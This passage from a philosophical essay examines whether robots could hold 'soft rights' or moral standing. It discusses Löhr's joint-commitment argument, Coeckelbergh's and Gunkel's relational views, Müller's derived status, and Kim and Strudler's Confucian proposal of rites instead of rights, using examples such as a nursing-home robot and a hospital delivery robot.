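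Responsibility might lie with nobody. Rain can ruin a barbecue without anyone owing the guests an apology, and Philip Nickel, one of Löhr's opponents, says that nobody may be responsible for what a machine says. Löhr thinks this would leave people with no language to describe their conversations with chatbots, so he prefers to broaden the concept of responsibility. But a driver can say that the satnav told her to turn left without thinking that it owes her anything when the road is closed. Broadening the concept is also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that people wouldn't be misapplying the existing words.

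A more serious weakness is that the soup and oven examples both involve mistakes by the machine, so they support the view that a robot could owe something to its partner. For a robot to have rights, the partner must owe something to the robot. Löhr's examples of that, such as the late arrival, are the ones in which the owner's loss most easily explains the complaint.

Other people may have claims too. In Löhr's robot version of the walk, Anita's demand for a reason to speed up makes sense if she and Arnold both work for someone who wants them to move fast while using little energy. But then that employer seems to be the person Arnold would let down by wasting energy. If three other people were waiting for the timber on a building site, he would let them down as well. Löhr doesn't discuss whether Arnold would owe the robot anything beyond what he owes these people.

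A defender of Löhr could compare Anita to a carpenter from an agency. If Arnold keeps the carpenter waiting, the agency may bill him and the rest of the crew may be annoyed, but the carpenter also has a complaint, which the agency can't withdraw by telling Arnold not to worry. This shows that a partner's claim can exist alongside an employer's, but not that a robot has such a claim. An important difference is that whoever controls Anita's settings can delete the condition about punctuality, while the agency can't change the carpenter in this way.

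The difference is greatest if Arnold owns Anita himself. A joint commitment binds Jack partly because he can't get out of it without Sue's agreement, but Arnold could quickly release himself using a menu. In Hohfeld's terms, Anita would have no immunity. Löhr's argument is therefore most convincing when the human partner has no control over the robot, as when a company sends a robot to work alongside another firm's staff.

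### Why this is a soft right

If the inference works, Anita's entitlement fits the working definition of a soft right better than anything in the surveys or in Kant's argument. Arnold has a directed duty to Anita, because the demand comes from the partner he is working with. If he ignores it, he faces criticism and perhaps the loss of a partner, but he can't be taken to court.

Löhr says little about how much weight the robot's entitlement has, but Gilbert's account suggests a lower limit. Personal inclination isn't a sufficient reason to break a joint commitment, so Arnold can't stay in bed just because he feels like it. The entitlement is therefore more than a courtesy, though almost any serious reason could outweigh it, because waiting does no harm to a robot without feelings. Two climbers on a rope have much weightier claims on each other, because each could die if the other let go.

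The right is also limited to the task. Löhr leaves the owner free to switch Anita off, at least if there is no reason to think that the robot is conscious, and he says that his argument does not give robots a right not to be harmed. But he also says that Anita was entitled not to be pushed by John. These statements are compatible if John's duty comes from his arrangement with Anita, which makes him sandwiches on the condition that he does not push it. A stranger who pushed Anita in the street would have no such arrangement with it.

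In the nursing home, a carer who lifted residents together with a cooperob might owe it a warning before she let go. The grandson has only twisted the robot's arm and never worked with it, so on this account he would owe it nothing.

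## Moral consideration that depends on relationships

A resident of the nursing home may have greeted the robot every morning for a year, given it a name and worried when it was sent for repairs. She and the robot share no task, so Löhr's account can't explain why she might feel that she owes it something. Coeckelbergh thinks that a relationship like hers can matter morally even if the robot feels nothing.

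He proposed this in 2010. He thought robots that could demand their rights belonged to science fiction or the far future, so he asked what people might owe to the robots they would soon be living with. He considers giving something rights a particularly strong form of moral consideration, because it implies that the thing has a worth that people must respect whatever else is at stake. Weaker forms are possible. He quotes a comparison in which receiving moral consideration is like showing up on a radar screen, and the strength of the signal is a separate question.

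He then suggests that people could speak of "soft rights", which some robots would have because they take part in social life. These rights would not be as "hard" as human rights, since robots would get less consideration, and only through their social relations. But he has doubts about the term, because calling such rights soft suggests that the usual way of deciding moral status is right, which he denies. He thinks people may need a different vocabulary altogether. His soft rights also differ from those in the working definition, because he doesn't discuss what should follow a breach.

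### Doubts about properties

The usual way of deciding moral status starts from properties of the thing itself, such as sentience. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. This entity has a certain property, such as the capacity to suffer.
2. Anything with that property has a certain moral status.
3. So this entity has that moral status.

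DeGrazia's case for sentient robots has this form. Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. Nobody can directly observe another being's suffering, so the first premise is always open to question. The second is also open to question because there is no "Book of Values" in which to look up which properties matter.

Coeckelbergh also objects that small children don't always have the properties philosophers choose, and that nobody thinks a person loses her moral status while she is asleep. Choosing less demanding properties doesn't help much. Some philosophers have proposed interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which a robot might have, but a newborn baby is neither very interactive nor very autonomous. Basing moral status on properties also fits badly with how people treat robots. Elderly people stroke Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal, and talk to it as they would to a pet. People with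 robot pets usually know that the pets are machines. Anyone who bases status on properties has to call this behaviour a mistake, and Coeckelbergh thinks that calling it a mistake explains very little.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Doubt about whether a robot suffers is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that suffering is irrelevant. A jury often can't be certain whether a defendant is guilty, but his guilt doesn't depend on how the jury relates to him. As for Paro, people also shout advice at footballers on television while knowing that the players can't hear. The complaint about babies is a serious problem for anyone who bases moral status on rationality, but a much smaller one for DeGrazia, since babies can feel.

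### Relations and appearances

Coeckelbergh would rather ask how people relate to a robot than what the robot is. He uses "relation" in two senses. The first is how things relate to each other. A robot in a nursing home, for example, has a history there and a place among the residents, the staff and the other machines. The second, which he gives more weight, is how the person judging the robot's moral status relates to it. The question of status comes up only when someone encounters the robot and thinks about it in the language of a particular culture.

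"Appearance" here means how that person experiences the robot in that situation, not an illusion. He draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of things as people experience them, and holds that nobody has access to a robot except through experience. The engineer sees a machine and the resident sees a companion, and neither view is automatically correct. The robot's properties still matter, but only as people experience them. A robot that seems hurt therefore has a morally relevant feature, whatever is happening in its circuits.

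On this approach, how a robot should be treated depends on its place in people's lives, so it makes no sense to ask about the rights of robots in general. A factory arm and a robot that keeps someone company might deserve different treatment even if they are equally intelligent. Coeckelbergh makes a similar point about pigs. He would compare how people treat pigs in meat production with how they treat their pets before asking what kind of animal a pig is. This is a good way to expose inconsistency, but the order of the questions is odd, because a pig's pain doesn't depend on whether anyone treats it as a pet.

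He thinks people would have some obligations towards some robots, and that nobody can say what these are without looking at the particular relationship. He doubts that robots will ever confront people as full "others", but thinks there may be room for moral experience somewhere between a full "other" and a mere machine.

### "It", "she" and "you"

Language is central to Coeckelbergh's account. In 2011 he described how people's pronouns change when they live with a robot. At first they call it "it", and later perhaps "he" or "she". When they start talking to the robot as well as about it, it becomes "you", and eventually they might say that "we" had a good time. He cites a study in which a nursing-home resident told a robotic doll, "I love you. Do you love me?" He calls the doll a quasi-other for her, more than an object but less than a subject, and thinks that her saying "you" helped give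 it that status.

*When Machines Talk* (2020) makes the same point about names. How people treat a robot, and its status among them, dep

 partly on whether they give it a personal name or call it a machine. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who observed that a banknote counts as money because people collectively declare that it does. But in *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) denies that individuals can change a robot's status just by choosing new words. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from a "form of life", the shared practices in which people use them. If a family declares its vacuum cleaner a cousin but goes on living with it as before, the machine's status changes very little.

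There is some evidence that the words used for a robot affect how people treat it. Coeckelbergh proposed that researchers introduce the same robot to one group by name, as "she", and to another as "it", and see whether the groups treat it differently. Darling ran a similar experiment with Hexbugs, toy robots that look like insects. Participants watched one for a while and then had to smash it. As Coeckelbergh reports, they hesitated significantly more when the robot came with a name or a lifelike backstory, though it was otherwise the same. This does not show whether they were right to hesitate more. A farmer's daughter may find it harder to eat a lamb that she has named, even though an unnamed lamb had just as much to lose.

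Words for suffering raise a similar problem. Suzuki and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some showing painful situations, such as a knife about to cut a finger. People seemed to empathise with both, though more strongly with the human hands. In *La Cour des Miracles*, an installation by Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers, machines groan and appear to be in pain. Coeckelbergh thinks visitors recognise a language of suffering but have no accepted way to talk about what they feel, because everyone has agreed to call the machines things.

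An obvious objection is that the suffering is fake. Coeckelbergh asks how sure anyone can be of that, and suggests erring on the side of caution in case it is real. But if people should be careful because the machine might really be suffering, then a property of the machine matters, and the visitor's relation to it is at best a way of noticing that property. It is also unclear where such caution would end. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, points out that nobody can be absolutely certain that trees have no feelings either, but denies that people should therefore treat trees as sentient.

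Coeckelbergh has another argument against people who find it deceptive or offensive to talk to a robot. If they saw it as a mere object, he says, they would think the conversation silly but not immoral, so their outrage shows that it already appears to them as a quasi-other. But somebody could be outraged at a company for selling pretend affection to lonely people and still see the robot as a mere object.

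Two commentaries on Coeckelbergh's 2011 argument question the notion of a quasi-other. *The Quasi-Other as a Sobject* objects that the word "quasi" still measures robots against humans, and proposes the word "sobject" for technical objects with which people can have deeper relations than with ordinary ones. *Language and Robots* argues that people's views of robots change in the opposite direction from the one Coeckelbergh expects. Influenced by films and stories, people are at first willing to see robots as nearly human, but after talking to them for a while they learn that robots are merely machines. In *Response*, Coeckelbergh (2022) himself calls the notion of a quasi-other dangerously indeterminate. If *Language and Robots* is right, the resident's affection may not last, and on the relational account the robot's standing would fade with it.

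### Can robots have rights, and should they?

Gunkel arrives at a similar view by a different route. He separates the question whether robots *can* have rights from the question whether they *should*, the distinction behind his survey with Ivanov. Müller reproduces the table in which Gunkel sorts other writers by their answers, in essence as follows:

| | Robots should not have rights | Robots should have rights |
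|---|---|---|
| Robots cannot have rights | Searle, with those who see robots as instruments | Darling |
| Robots can have rights | Joanna Bryson, who compares robots to slaves | Nick Bostrom, Ben Goertzel and Robert Sparrow, who look to a robot's properties |

The table shows that answering "no" to either question, whether robots can have rights or whether they should, doesn't settle the other. Bryson leaves open whether some future robot could be a moral patient, but thinks people should treat robots as property. Müller finds Darling's position contradictory as the table presents it, since it is strange to say that robots should have what they can't have. The contradiction disappears if "rights" means moral claims in the first question and legal protections in the second. Darling can then hold that robots have no moral claims of their own but that the law should protect some of them.

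Gunkel eventually rejects his own table because he doesn't think the factual question and the moral one separate so neatly. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics comes before any theory of what exists. In Levinas's view, I have to respond to someone who faces me before I work out what kind of being it is. Levinas restricted this to human beings. Gunkel questions that limit and concludes that a robot's moral status may depend on how people decide to respond when they face it and not on what it is.

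People often respond to something before they know what it is. A woman who hears a cry from a canal runs towards it before she knows whether a child or a parrot made the sound. If she finds a loudspeaker, she can go home. She was right to run, but whether anyone needed rescuing depended on what had made the sound. Gunkel's order seems correct as a description of what happens first, but he also needs it to be the order of justification.

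In later work, Gunkel claims that the categories "person" and "thing" don't fit robots. Law has traditionally sorted much of the world into persons, who hold rights, and things, which persons own and use. A robot that a family talks to at breakfast lacks what people usually expect of a person, yet the family doesn't treat it like a toaster. For much the same reason, Kahn and colleagues suspected that children were forming a new category. But the old categories may be more flexible than Gunkel allows. In many countries a pet is legally its owner's property, and the owner still may not torment it. With a new category, people would also still have to decide what they owed to the robots in it.

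### Müller's pencils

Müller thinks that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have made moral status depend on a whim. He reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

Müller then applies the same argument to pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care, so the argument implies that pencils have moral status, which he considers close to absurd. He thinks this conclusion is no more plausible if the person has thought about the matter and *wants* to feel responsible, or if a whole society worships pencils. Its members could ask visitors to respect their pencils and customs, but a visitor wouldn't have to conclude that pencils had moral status, any more than she would have to accept a society's view that red-haired women had none. Müller also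 objects that if attitudes determine moral status, nobody can be wrong about it and no society can make moral progress.

The first premise is cruder than Coeckelbergh's view. He thinks moral status grows slowly out of shared language and habits, and he denies that a person can confer it by deciding to, so one man's fondness for pencils wouldn't be enough. Eight years before Müller's article, Coeckelbergh also wrote that some ascriptions of moral status are better than others, but he denied that a theory could settle which ones in advance, without attention to particular situations.

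This is a decent reply to the lone pencil lover, but the pencil-worshippers have plenty of shared language and habits. To say that they are mistaken, Coeckelbergh needs a standard that doesn't come from their own way of life, and he doesn't provide one. His own argument seems to need such a standard too. He distrusts confident claims about moral status partly because people have often been mistaken, for instance when they gave slaves no moral standing. But if a slave's standing had depended on how his society saw him, the slave owners would not have been mistaken.

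A defender of the relational view could answer that the relationship itself exposed the mistake. An owner who gave orders, made threats and feared a revolt was dealing with somebody who could understand, suffer and resent, so his conduct contradicted his claim that the slave was a thing. This is a good answer and shows how attention to relationships can correct a prejudice, but it works because the slave really could understand and suffer. The company that built a robot may have designed the conduct that makes it look like somebody.

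John Danaher avoids the problem with the pencil-worshippers by considering how a thing behaves instead of people's attitudes toward it. He argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that everyone agrees has significant moral status, people should give the robot the same status. Pencils fail this test in every society. Müller replies that good evidence of moral status isn't the same as having it, and that a robot could be a machine that produces misleading evidence. He is right about the distinction, but people who have no better evidence must still decide how to act.

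### Derived moral status

Müller thinks it would be wrong to step on his pencil, a child's teddy bear or somebody's religious symbol. These objects deserve consideration because their owners have moral status and care what happens to the objects. Müller calls this "derived moral status" and compares it to the value of money, which comes from people and not from the paper.

In the terms of the three questions, this is an indirect duty, but it still improves on talking only about property. When the grandson cracks the robot's joint, he may wrong the resident who loves the robot as well as the company that owns it, and the company can't forgive him on her behalf. Derived status also comes in degrees. A dead brother's pencil may have a lot of it, while a pencil from a box of fifty has hardly any. So Müller can explain why a robot seems to deserve some consideration without saying that anyone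 owes it anything.

Coeckelbergh had already considered arguments of this type in 2010 and found them not very moral, because they locate the whole reason for consideration in the person who gives it. He thinks some of the reason should lie with whatever receives it. He makes the same complaint about the virtue-ethics argument against kicking robots. He is surely right about animals, since someone who spares a dog only to please its owner gives no weight to the dog itself. However, the two sides disagree about whether a robot itself provides any reason for consideration. The disagreement may be narrowing, as Müller observes that Coeckelbergh has more recently taken indirect moral standing into account.

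Derived status is a claim about why *other* people should be careful with the robot, so it can be true even if the resident never thinks about herself. She might protest that Müller has misunderstood her because she worries about the robot and not her own feelings, but her worry doesn't contradict the claim. Similarly, a child who tucks in a doll is thinking about the doll, while her father steps over it for her sake.

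Müller also doubts that most AI systems contain an individual that could have moral status of its own. One program might run a whole fleet of nursing-home robots, and the company might replace the resident's robot overnight and copy its memories to the new one. It would then be hard to say whether she owed her duty to the old body or to the program. Derived status avoids this difficulty because it depends on what she cares about, which the company could find out by asking her.

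### Whether the approach is still about humans

Coeckelbergh presents his approach partly as a way to question the sharp divide that Western thought draws between humans and everything else. Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the approach is itself covertly human-centred. If a robot's standing depends on how it appears to people, he argues, then human perceptions and values decide everything, and the robot matters only as far as it makes an impression on them.

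Coeckelbergh admits that humans ascribe moral status. That part of Sætra's charge is harmless, because it applies to every moral theory humans have written, including DeGrazia's. But on DeGrazia's theory, a pig in a sealed barn has moral status because it can suffer, whether or not any person ever thinks about it. Coeckelbergh instead makes the status itself depend on the human side of the relation, and on that point Sætra's charge seems fair.

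Most of the children in the Robovie study thought it would be wrong for aliens to crush robots on an earth with no people. It is difficult to see how the relational approach could support this judgment, since nobody would be there to whom the robots could appear as companions. Coeckelbergh might point to the other sense of "relation", since the robots could have a shared history and places in each other's lives. He wanted a "social ecology" in which humans and other entities depend on and adapt to one another. That would make the approach less human-centred, but thermostats in a large building also adapt to one another, and nobody thinks the caretaker therefore owes them anything. To explain why some relations matter and others don't, he would probably have to say something about the entities that are related.

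### Harm to people

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argue in *Robot rights?* that the whole debate is misguided. They too start from relations, holding that people are bound up with the objects around them, so that a park bench is a different thing to a skateboarder and to a homeless person. But they draw the opposite conclusion to Coeckelbergh's. They see a robot as part of how humans live in the world, like a blind person's cane, and not as somebody humans have a relationship with. In their view, people should look after things because other people made them or gave them as presents, which is close to Müller's derived status.

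Birhane and van Dijk illustrate this with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which participants believed they were giving painful shocks to a man who was really an actor. Some suffered badly afterwards, and one checked the death notices in a newspaper for fear of having killed him. The participants believed they had done something terrible, but they had done the actor no injustice. Birhane and van Dijk put the robot in the actor's position. If people treat robots as slaves, the possible victims are the people who turn themselves into slave owners, and perhaps the society that gets used to it.

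Their objection to the politics of the debate is sharper. Coeckelbergh wrote in 2010 that "we have emancipated slaves, women, and some animals", while laying out an argument that robots might be next. Birhane and van Dijk say that this "we" reflects a Western white man's perspective. They also argue that listing robots with slaves degrades the slaves. Slavery was wrong because it used people as instruments, and a robot is a prime example of an instrument. Coeckelbergh was describing how defenders of robot rights might argue from shared properties, and he went on to criticise that kind of argument, but the complaint about his wording still seems right.

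Finally, they say that the debate draws attention away from harm that machines already do to people. They mention biased systems, the exploitation of human workers and the loss of privacy, all of which fall hardest on those with the least power. This causal claim is hard to verify, because a philosopher who stopped writing about robots might turn to labour conditions or to something unrelated. The worry is more serious for conferences, newspapers and parliamentary committees, because their time is limited.

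Defenders of the debate reply that asking who counts as a "who" also reveals how people have excluded one another. Coeckelbergh says that a critical study of how people talk about robots implies a critical study of society and culture. Whether it does depends on the questions researchers ask. In studying the resident and her robot, they could ask who receives the recordings of their conversations, whether the home has cut its staff since the robot arrived, and why only a bored grandson visits her. Birhane and van Dijk could approve of that relational inquiry. If researchers asked only whether her calling the robot "you" had turned it into a quasi-other, Birhane and van Dijk's objection would have some merit.

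### Loved in one house, ignored in the next

Suppose two neighbouring families, the Bakers and the Osmans, buy the same model of robot. The Bakers call theirs Pip. The children say goodnight to it and tell each other off for leaving it out in the rain. The Osmans call theirs "the machine", have it carry the laundry and keep it in a cupboard.

Coeckelbergh's account describes very well how the families came to treat the robots so differently. He can point to the name, the pronouns, the bedtime habit and whatever the parents said on the first day. When discussing Darling's experiments, he is careful to say that a robot's standing depends "descriptively" on how people talk about it. But he also wants to say that people have obligations towards some robots, so he has to say something about what the families *ought* to do.

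If obligations follow the relationship, the Osmans owe their robot little because they have given it little. Nobody would accept this about a dog. An owner who had never bothered to love his dog would be more open to criticism for it, because the dog needs food and company whether he loves it or not. The Osmans' robot doesn't seem to need anything for its own sake, so it is hard to say what they are neglecting. If they are only missing an experience that the Bakers enjoy, that is no loss to the robot.

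Coeckelbergh remarks that soft rights would go to robots that take part in social life, so these rights could be graded by how much a robot takes part, which an outsider could check. But the Osmans' robot does the laundry every day, while Pip may spend most of its time on the sofa. The Osmans' robot ranks above Pip by contribution to the household but below it by affection. Coeckelbergh offers no rule for choosing between these measures, and he probably wouldn't want one, given his distrust of general criteria.

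Friendship might be a better model. People owe their friends things that they don't owe strangers, and everybody can accept that rule, so it isn't the relativism that worries Müller. Anyone could agree that the Bakers owe Pip a proper goodbye before they scrap it and that the Osmans don't owe their robot one. On this model, the relational approach could grade consideration. But friendship adds to duties that people already have towards each other. Dropping a friend without a word hurts them, and even a stranger has a claim not to be hurt. Pip has no known claim that the relationship could add to.

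Suppose the Bakers move abroad, leave their robot Pip to the Osmans and forget it within a year. As long as the Bakers cared about Pip, the Osmans had a reason to be careful with it, and derived status explains that reason well enough. Müller would say that the reason disappeared when the Bakers forgot. Coeckelbergh could say that Pip's history still counts, but if standing depends on how a robot appears to the people around it, Pip now has no more standing than the identical robot in the cupboard. A claim that disappears when everybody loses interest gives its holder very little protection, and a robot that nobody likes gets the least.

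The Bakers' custom could still amount to a soft right while it lasts, if the children think they owe it to Pip to bring it in from the rain, and are right. The relational approach can explain why they think so. Whether the custom is good depends on something else, such as what it teaches the children or, as a Confucian might say, how it trains them in respect.

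## Rites instead of rights

The Bakers' habit of bringing Pip in from the rain looks more like a household ritual than a way of enforcing anybody's rights. In 2023 Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, who both work on business ethics, proposed that people should treat robots in general as bearers of rites, not rights. Kim said in a statement from Carnegie Mellon University, where he teaches, that granting rights "is not the only way to address the moral status of robots". The proposal goes further and would give robots the duties that come with their roles but no rights.

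### Li and ren

The proposal relies on two Confucian terms. One is *li*, or ritual propriety, which comes from a word for arranging vessels at a religious ceremony, but Confucian texts also use it for everyday practices such as giving gifts and addressing people properly. Kim and Strudler define a rite as a sequence of acts, usually by more than one agent, that has symbolic meaning. By performing it, the participants recognise the value of what they are doing together and take a stance towards each other. Kim and Strudler give the example of a handshake, in which one person holds out a hand and the other takes it, and neither has to pull or give an order.

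*Ren*, or humaneness, is the central moral ideal of Confucianism. In the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, Confucius says that people practise ren by restraining themselves and returning to li.

How someone performs a rite matters as well as whether they perform it. In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong cites Confucius's complaint that people think they honour their parents by feeding them, although they also feed their dogs and horses. Similarly, a child who mumbles "thank you" because an adult told her to has said the words without expressing gratitude.

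Kim and Strudler think this leads to a different idea of respect. On the rights view, I respect you by not interfering with your reasonable choices, and sometimes by helping you carry them out. On the Confucian view, I respect you by acting in ways that show I value you for your part in a shared practice. Confucius once compared his student Zigong to a jade sacrificial vessel, and Kim and Strudler take the vessel to be sacred because of its role in the ceremony. This account of why people matter is uncomfortable, since it is unclear how it applies to somebody who can't take part in anything. It is more comfortable when applied to robots, because people build them for a role.

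### Why rights seem the wrong tool

Robots nearly always work with people, whether in nursing homes, factories or armies. Kim and Strudler therefore think ethics should start from the team. In their view, assigning rights treats team members as separate parties with competing interests. A robot's rights could conflict with a person's, and somebody would have to decide between them.

Kim and Strudler also think that talking about rights changes how people behave. If your wife asks you to wash the dishes and you reply that you have a right not to, the reply may be true, but you could have given it to a stranger. It puts distance between you and her. They compare this with learning economics, which can make people less cooperative, and they worry that giving robots rights would turn shared tasks into contests.

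The example shows that invoking a right at the kitchen sink can hurt, but not that having the right does any harm. Your wife also has a right not to be hit, and the marriage would be no closer without it. Löhr's walkers are another difficulty for Kim and Strudler, because the slower friend's claim to a gentler pace comes from walking together and doesn't make the two adversaries. Their complaint is therefore much stronger against hard rights, which come with courts and penalties, than against soft ones.

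### A handover at the hospital

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied how hospital staff worked with an autonomous delivery robot. Some units resisted it, while the post-partum units, which care for women after childbirth, made it part of their work.

Suppose a robot like this comes to collect blood samples from a nurse called Ines. If it had a negative right against interference, she would have to avoid doing certain things, such as damaging it or trapping it in a cupboard. A rite would require more of both of them. The robot would wait at the door while she finished talking to a patient, then say what it had come for. Ines would put the samples carefully in its drawer, tell it which laboratory they were for, and wait for it to confirm, much as she would with a human porter.

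Now suppose Ines has had a bad night. She drops the samples in, calls the robot a stupid bin and shoves the drawer shut. Nothing breaks, and the samples arrive on time.

| What happens | If the robot has rights | If Ines and the robot bear rites |
|---|---|---|
| Ines traps the robot in a cupboard as a joke | She violates its right against interference | She abandons her part in the delivery |
| Ines insults the robot, but the samples arrive on time | She does nothing wrong to it, unless it has a right to courtesy | She does her part badly |
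| The robot interrupts Ines at a patient's bedside | The robot's own rights are silent on this | The robot does its part badly |
| Ines skips the handover because a patient has collapsed | The robot's claim, if it has one, gives way | Her role as a nurse comes first |

The vocabularies of rights and rites differ most in how they handle the insult. A hard right to courtesy would be absurd, because a court would have to hear a case about Ines calling the robot a stupid bin. A soft right could cover the insult, but only if Ines owed the robot courtesy, and nobody has shown that she does. The language of rites has a real advantage here, because her colleagues don't have to settle what the robot is before telling her that this is no way to hand over samples.

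### What happens to the victim

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that we need individual rights to explain why a victim can complain in a way that a spectator can't. In Kim and Strudler's example, Vik humiliates his colleague Matt for no reason. Anyone in the office can say that Vik behaved badly, but Matt seems to have a complaint of his own.

Kim and Strudler say that Confucian ethics can deal with wrongs without giving anyone this special standing. They use a basketball example from Craig Ihara, in which a player fails to pass to a teammate who is free under the basket. The teammate doesn't claim a right to the ball, but any member of the team could say that the player should have passed, because the mistake hurt the whole team.

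This seems right about basketball but wrong about Matt. If Vik apologised to everyone in the office except Matt, he would have left out the one person who could forgive him. Kim and Strudler can't reply that their model applies only to teams, because Vik and Matt work together. This omission matters much less with a robot, since there is no good evidence that the "stupid bin" felt humiliated. So the account may suit robots better than it suits the people for whom Confucians developed it.

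The proposal also leaves unclear who the duty is owed to. Kim and Strudler write that participants in a rite owe role obligations to one another. If Ines owes the robot a proper handover, then in Hohfeld's terms the robot has a claim to one, so the proposal still gives it a right. If she owes the handover to the team, the robot has no right, hard or soft.

The second reading fits Kim and Strudler's other examples better. They say that an engineer who recklessly endangers Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, fails in his role on the project, and that we needn't mention any right of Atlas's.

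### Whether a robot can take part

Kim and Strudler admitted in 2023 that robots lacked the mental and emotional capacities that Confucian rites require, but they thought later robots could come close enough. Functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states. If this is true, a robot that reasoned and behaved enough like a person would qualify. They expected such a robot to need both neural networks and explicit symbolic rules. Language models can now describe the etiquette of a handover quite well without a separate rulebook, although describing a rite isn't the same as taking part in one.

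For readers who reject functionalism, Kim and Strudler give the example of mountains. They say that the Japanese widely regard it as wrong to exploit certain mountains commercially, and that robots might have a similarly elevated status without being conscious. But neither a mountain nor the jade vessel takes part in a rite, so nobody can reproach it for doing so badly. Both examples support treating a robot as a sacred object, which is quite different from treating it as a teammate with duties.

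The rite may need the robot only as an object. *Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025) develops a Confucian account of technology that includes the idea of embedding rites in artefacts. On a view like this, engineers could build the form of a good handover into the robot's pause at the door and its request for a destination, while only Ines and the laboratory staff would participate in the rite.

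Another reading of Confucius requires less of a participant's mind. The philosopher Herbert Fingarette argued that Confucian ethics rests mainly on patterns of ritual interaction, and less on inward deliberation or free will. Chan defends Fingarette's central insight in *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency* against critics who say it neglects the mind and moral autonomy. If Fingarette is right, a robot that reliably does its part in a ritual is at least a more plausible participant.

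But Confucius condemned people who only put on a show of virtue, calling the "village goody man" a thief of virtue. Kim and Strudler reply that this man's fault is hypocrisy, and that a robot needn't pretend to have feelings. If robots must not pretend, many social robots would be ruled out, including Robovie, whose script had it say that a remark had hurt its feelings. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, questions more generally whether computational systems can cultivate ren or li.

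Kim and Strudler's last argument is that people who make robots in their own image degrade themselves if they treat those robots without respect. People owe this duty to themselves, so it is indirect and close to Kant's. The argument depends on the robot resembling a person, so it may not cover Ines's robot, which might be a cabinet on wheels.

### Robots that treat everyone as a master

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Anco Peeters and William McDonald also argue for moral consideration without rights. They think relationships with robots can justify some consideration, but they see no reason to call it a right, because people would not put a robot's preservation ahead of a human's rights.

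They add to the virtue argument about kicking by explaining why a social robot should affect character more than a car does. According to social recognition theory, people form their sense of self partly from how others treat them. An employee promoted to manager starts to see herself as one, and takes on the responsibilities, when her colleagues come to her for decisions.

A social robot seems to recognise its user when it turns to her and responds to her mood. Her reaction is real even though the recognition is simulated. Because the robot obeys her, she usually learns the role of a master. She doesn't have to earn this role, and a perfectly obedient robot never questions how she performs it. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald fear that she will grow used to this and expect the same from people. They admit that there is little evidence that robots corrupt their users in this way.

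Their account makes consideration depend on a person's relationship with the robot. They don't blame a worker who dismantles old robots all day for feeling nothing, because he has no relationship with them. A child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog does have one, and the parents might hold a funeral to help her cope with the loss. Kim and Strudler also mention funerals for pets, but as a sign that the animal has some status in the group, which implies that the robot dog's funeral would be partly for the dog.

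The accounts also differ about Ines. Kim and Strudler think a single insult spoils the handover, while Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald think an insult matters mainly if contempt becomes a habit, which is more likely if the robot accepts any treatment. Kim and Strudler want designers to build robots that can object to what people do, which might reduce this danger.

*The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) explores how designers could use Confucian ethics to decide how a robot should reason, speak and act. But it isn't obvious that being told off by a robot would improve anyone. A rebuke might make Ines more considerate, or it might just make a bad night worse. *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* (2023) explains that many philosophers and psychologists writing in English presume that shame is largely destructive, while Confucian philosophers connect it with moral development.

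*Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* raises a problem for the hope that robots could also help people practise virtue. It argues that cruelty to a robot deserves blame but kindness to one earns no praise, and it attributes the difference partly to the moral significance of self-deception. This seems right about praise, but kindness to a robot may still be useful practice. A medical student who breaks bad news to an actor, for example, deserves no credit for compassion but may get better at showing it.

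Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald themselves raise a deeper problem. Social robots encourage people to care about them as companions and to own them as tools. Making the robots less lifelike would spoil them for some of the patients who need them. Encouraging people to care more could make the conflict worse, because they would still buy, use and scrap something they cared about. The paper does not resolve this paradox.

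### Who decides what the rite is

A robot in a warehouse may tell workers which packages to move and when. Kim and Strudler say that such a robot can have legitimate authority if it is competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved, and that workers then have a duty to follow it properly. On their reading, authority depends on merit and can be lost, which is their answer to the charge that Confucianism entrenches hierarchy.

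The answer depends heavily on who judges the merit. A picker who can't keep up may not agree that the system creates value for her. Kim and Strudler say that people should tell the robot their objections when its authority becomes illegitimate, but managers probably set the pace, and the robot can't negotiate her contract. She would be better off with an enforceable right to a break. Rights may be adversarial, but some workplaces already are, and calling everyone a team can hide this. *Robot rights?* accuses the debate of neglecting this kind of harm to workers.

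Rites also vary between communities. Wong borrows the description of li as a "cultural grammar", which people need to share before they can understand each other's conduct. A care robot that waited politely for a request could seem considerate where people ask for help openly, but neglectful where they expect others to notice. Wong accepts that a Confucian approach would be conservative if li could hardly change, and says that it still needs an account of how li changes and why it should bind anyone. Not everyone in the Chinese tradition would accept that li is binding. Sparrow points out in *Re-animating the ancestors* that Daoists and Confucians disagree about the place of ritual in a good life.

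Even two nurses on the same ward may disagree. Ines's colleague thinks that calling the robot a "stupid bin" was disrespectful, while Ines says everybody talks to it like that and it's a sign of affection. Kim and Strudler would ask what the handover is for and whether the insult fits a good life for those involved. Those are sensible questions to start with, but both nurses could answer them and still disagree. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald refuse to give a general rule and consider this a strength, because so much depends on motive and context. They offer exemplars and codes of conduct instead. These are probably enough for manners, since a ward can function despite some disagreement about them.

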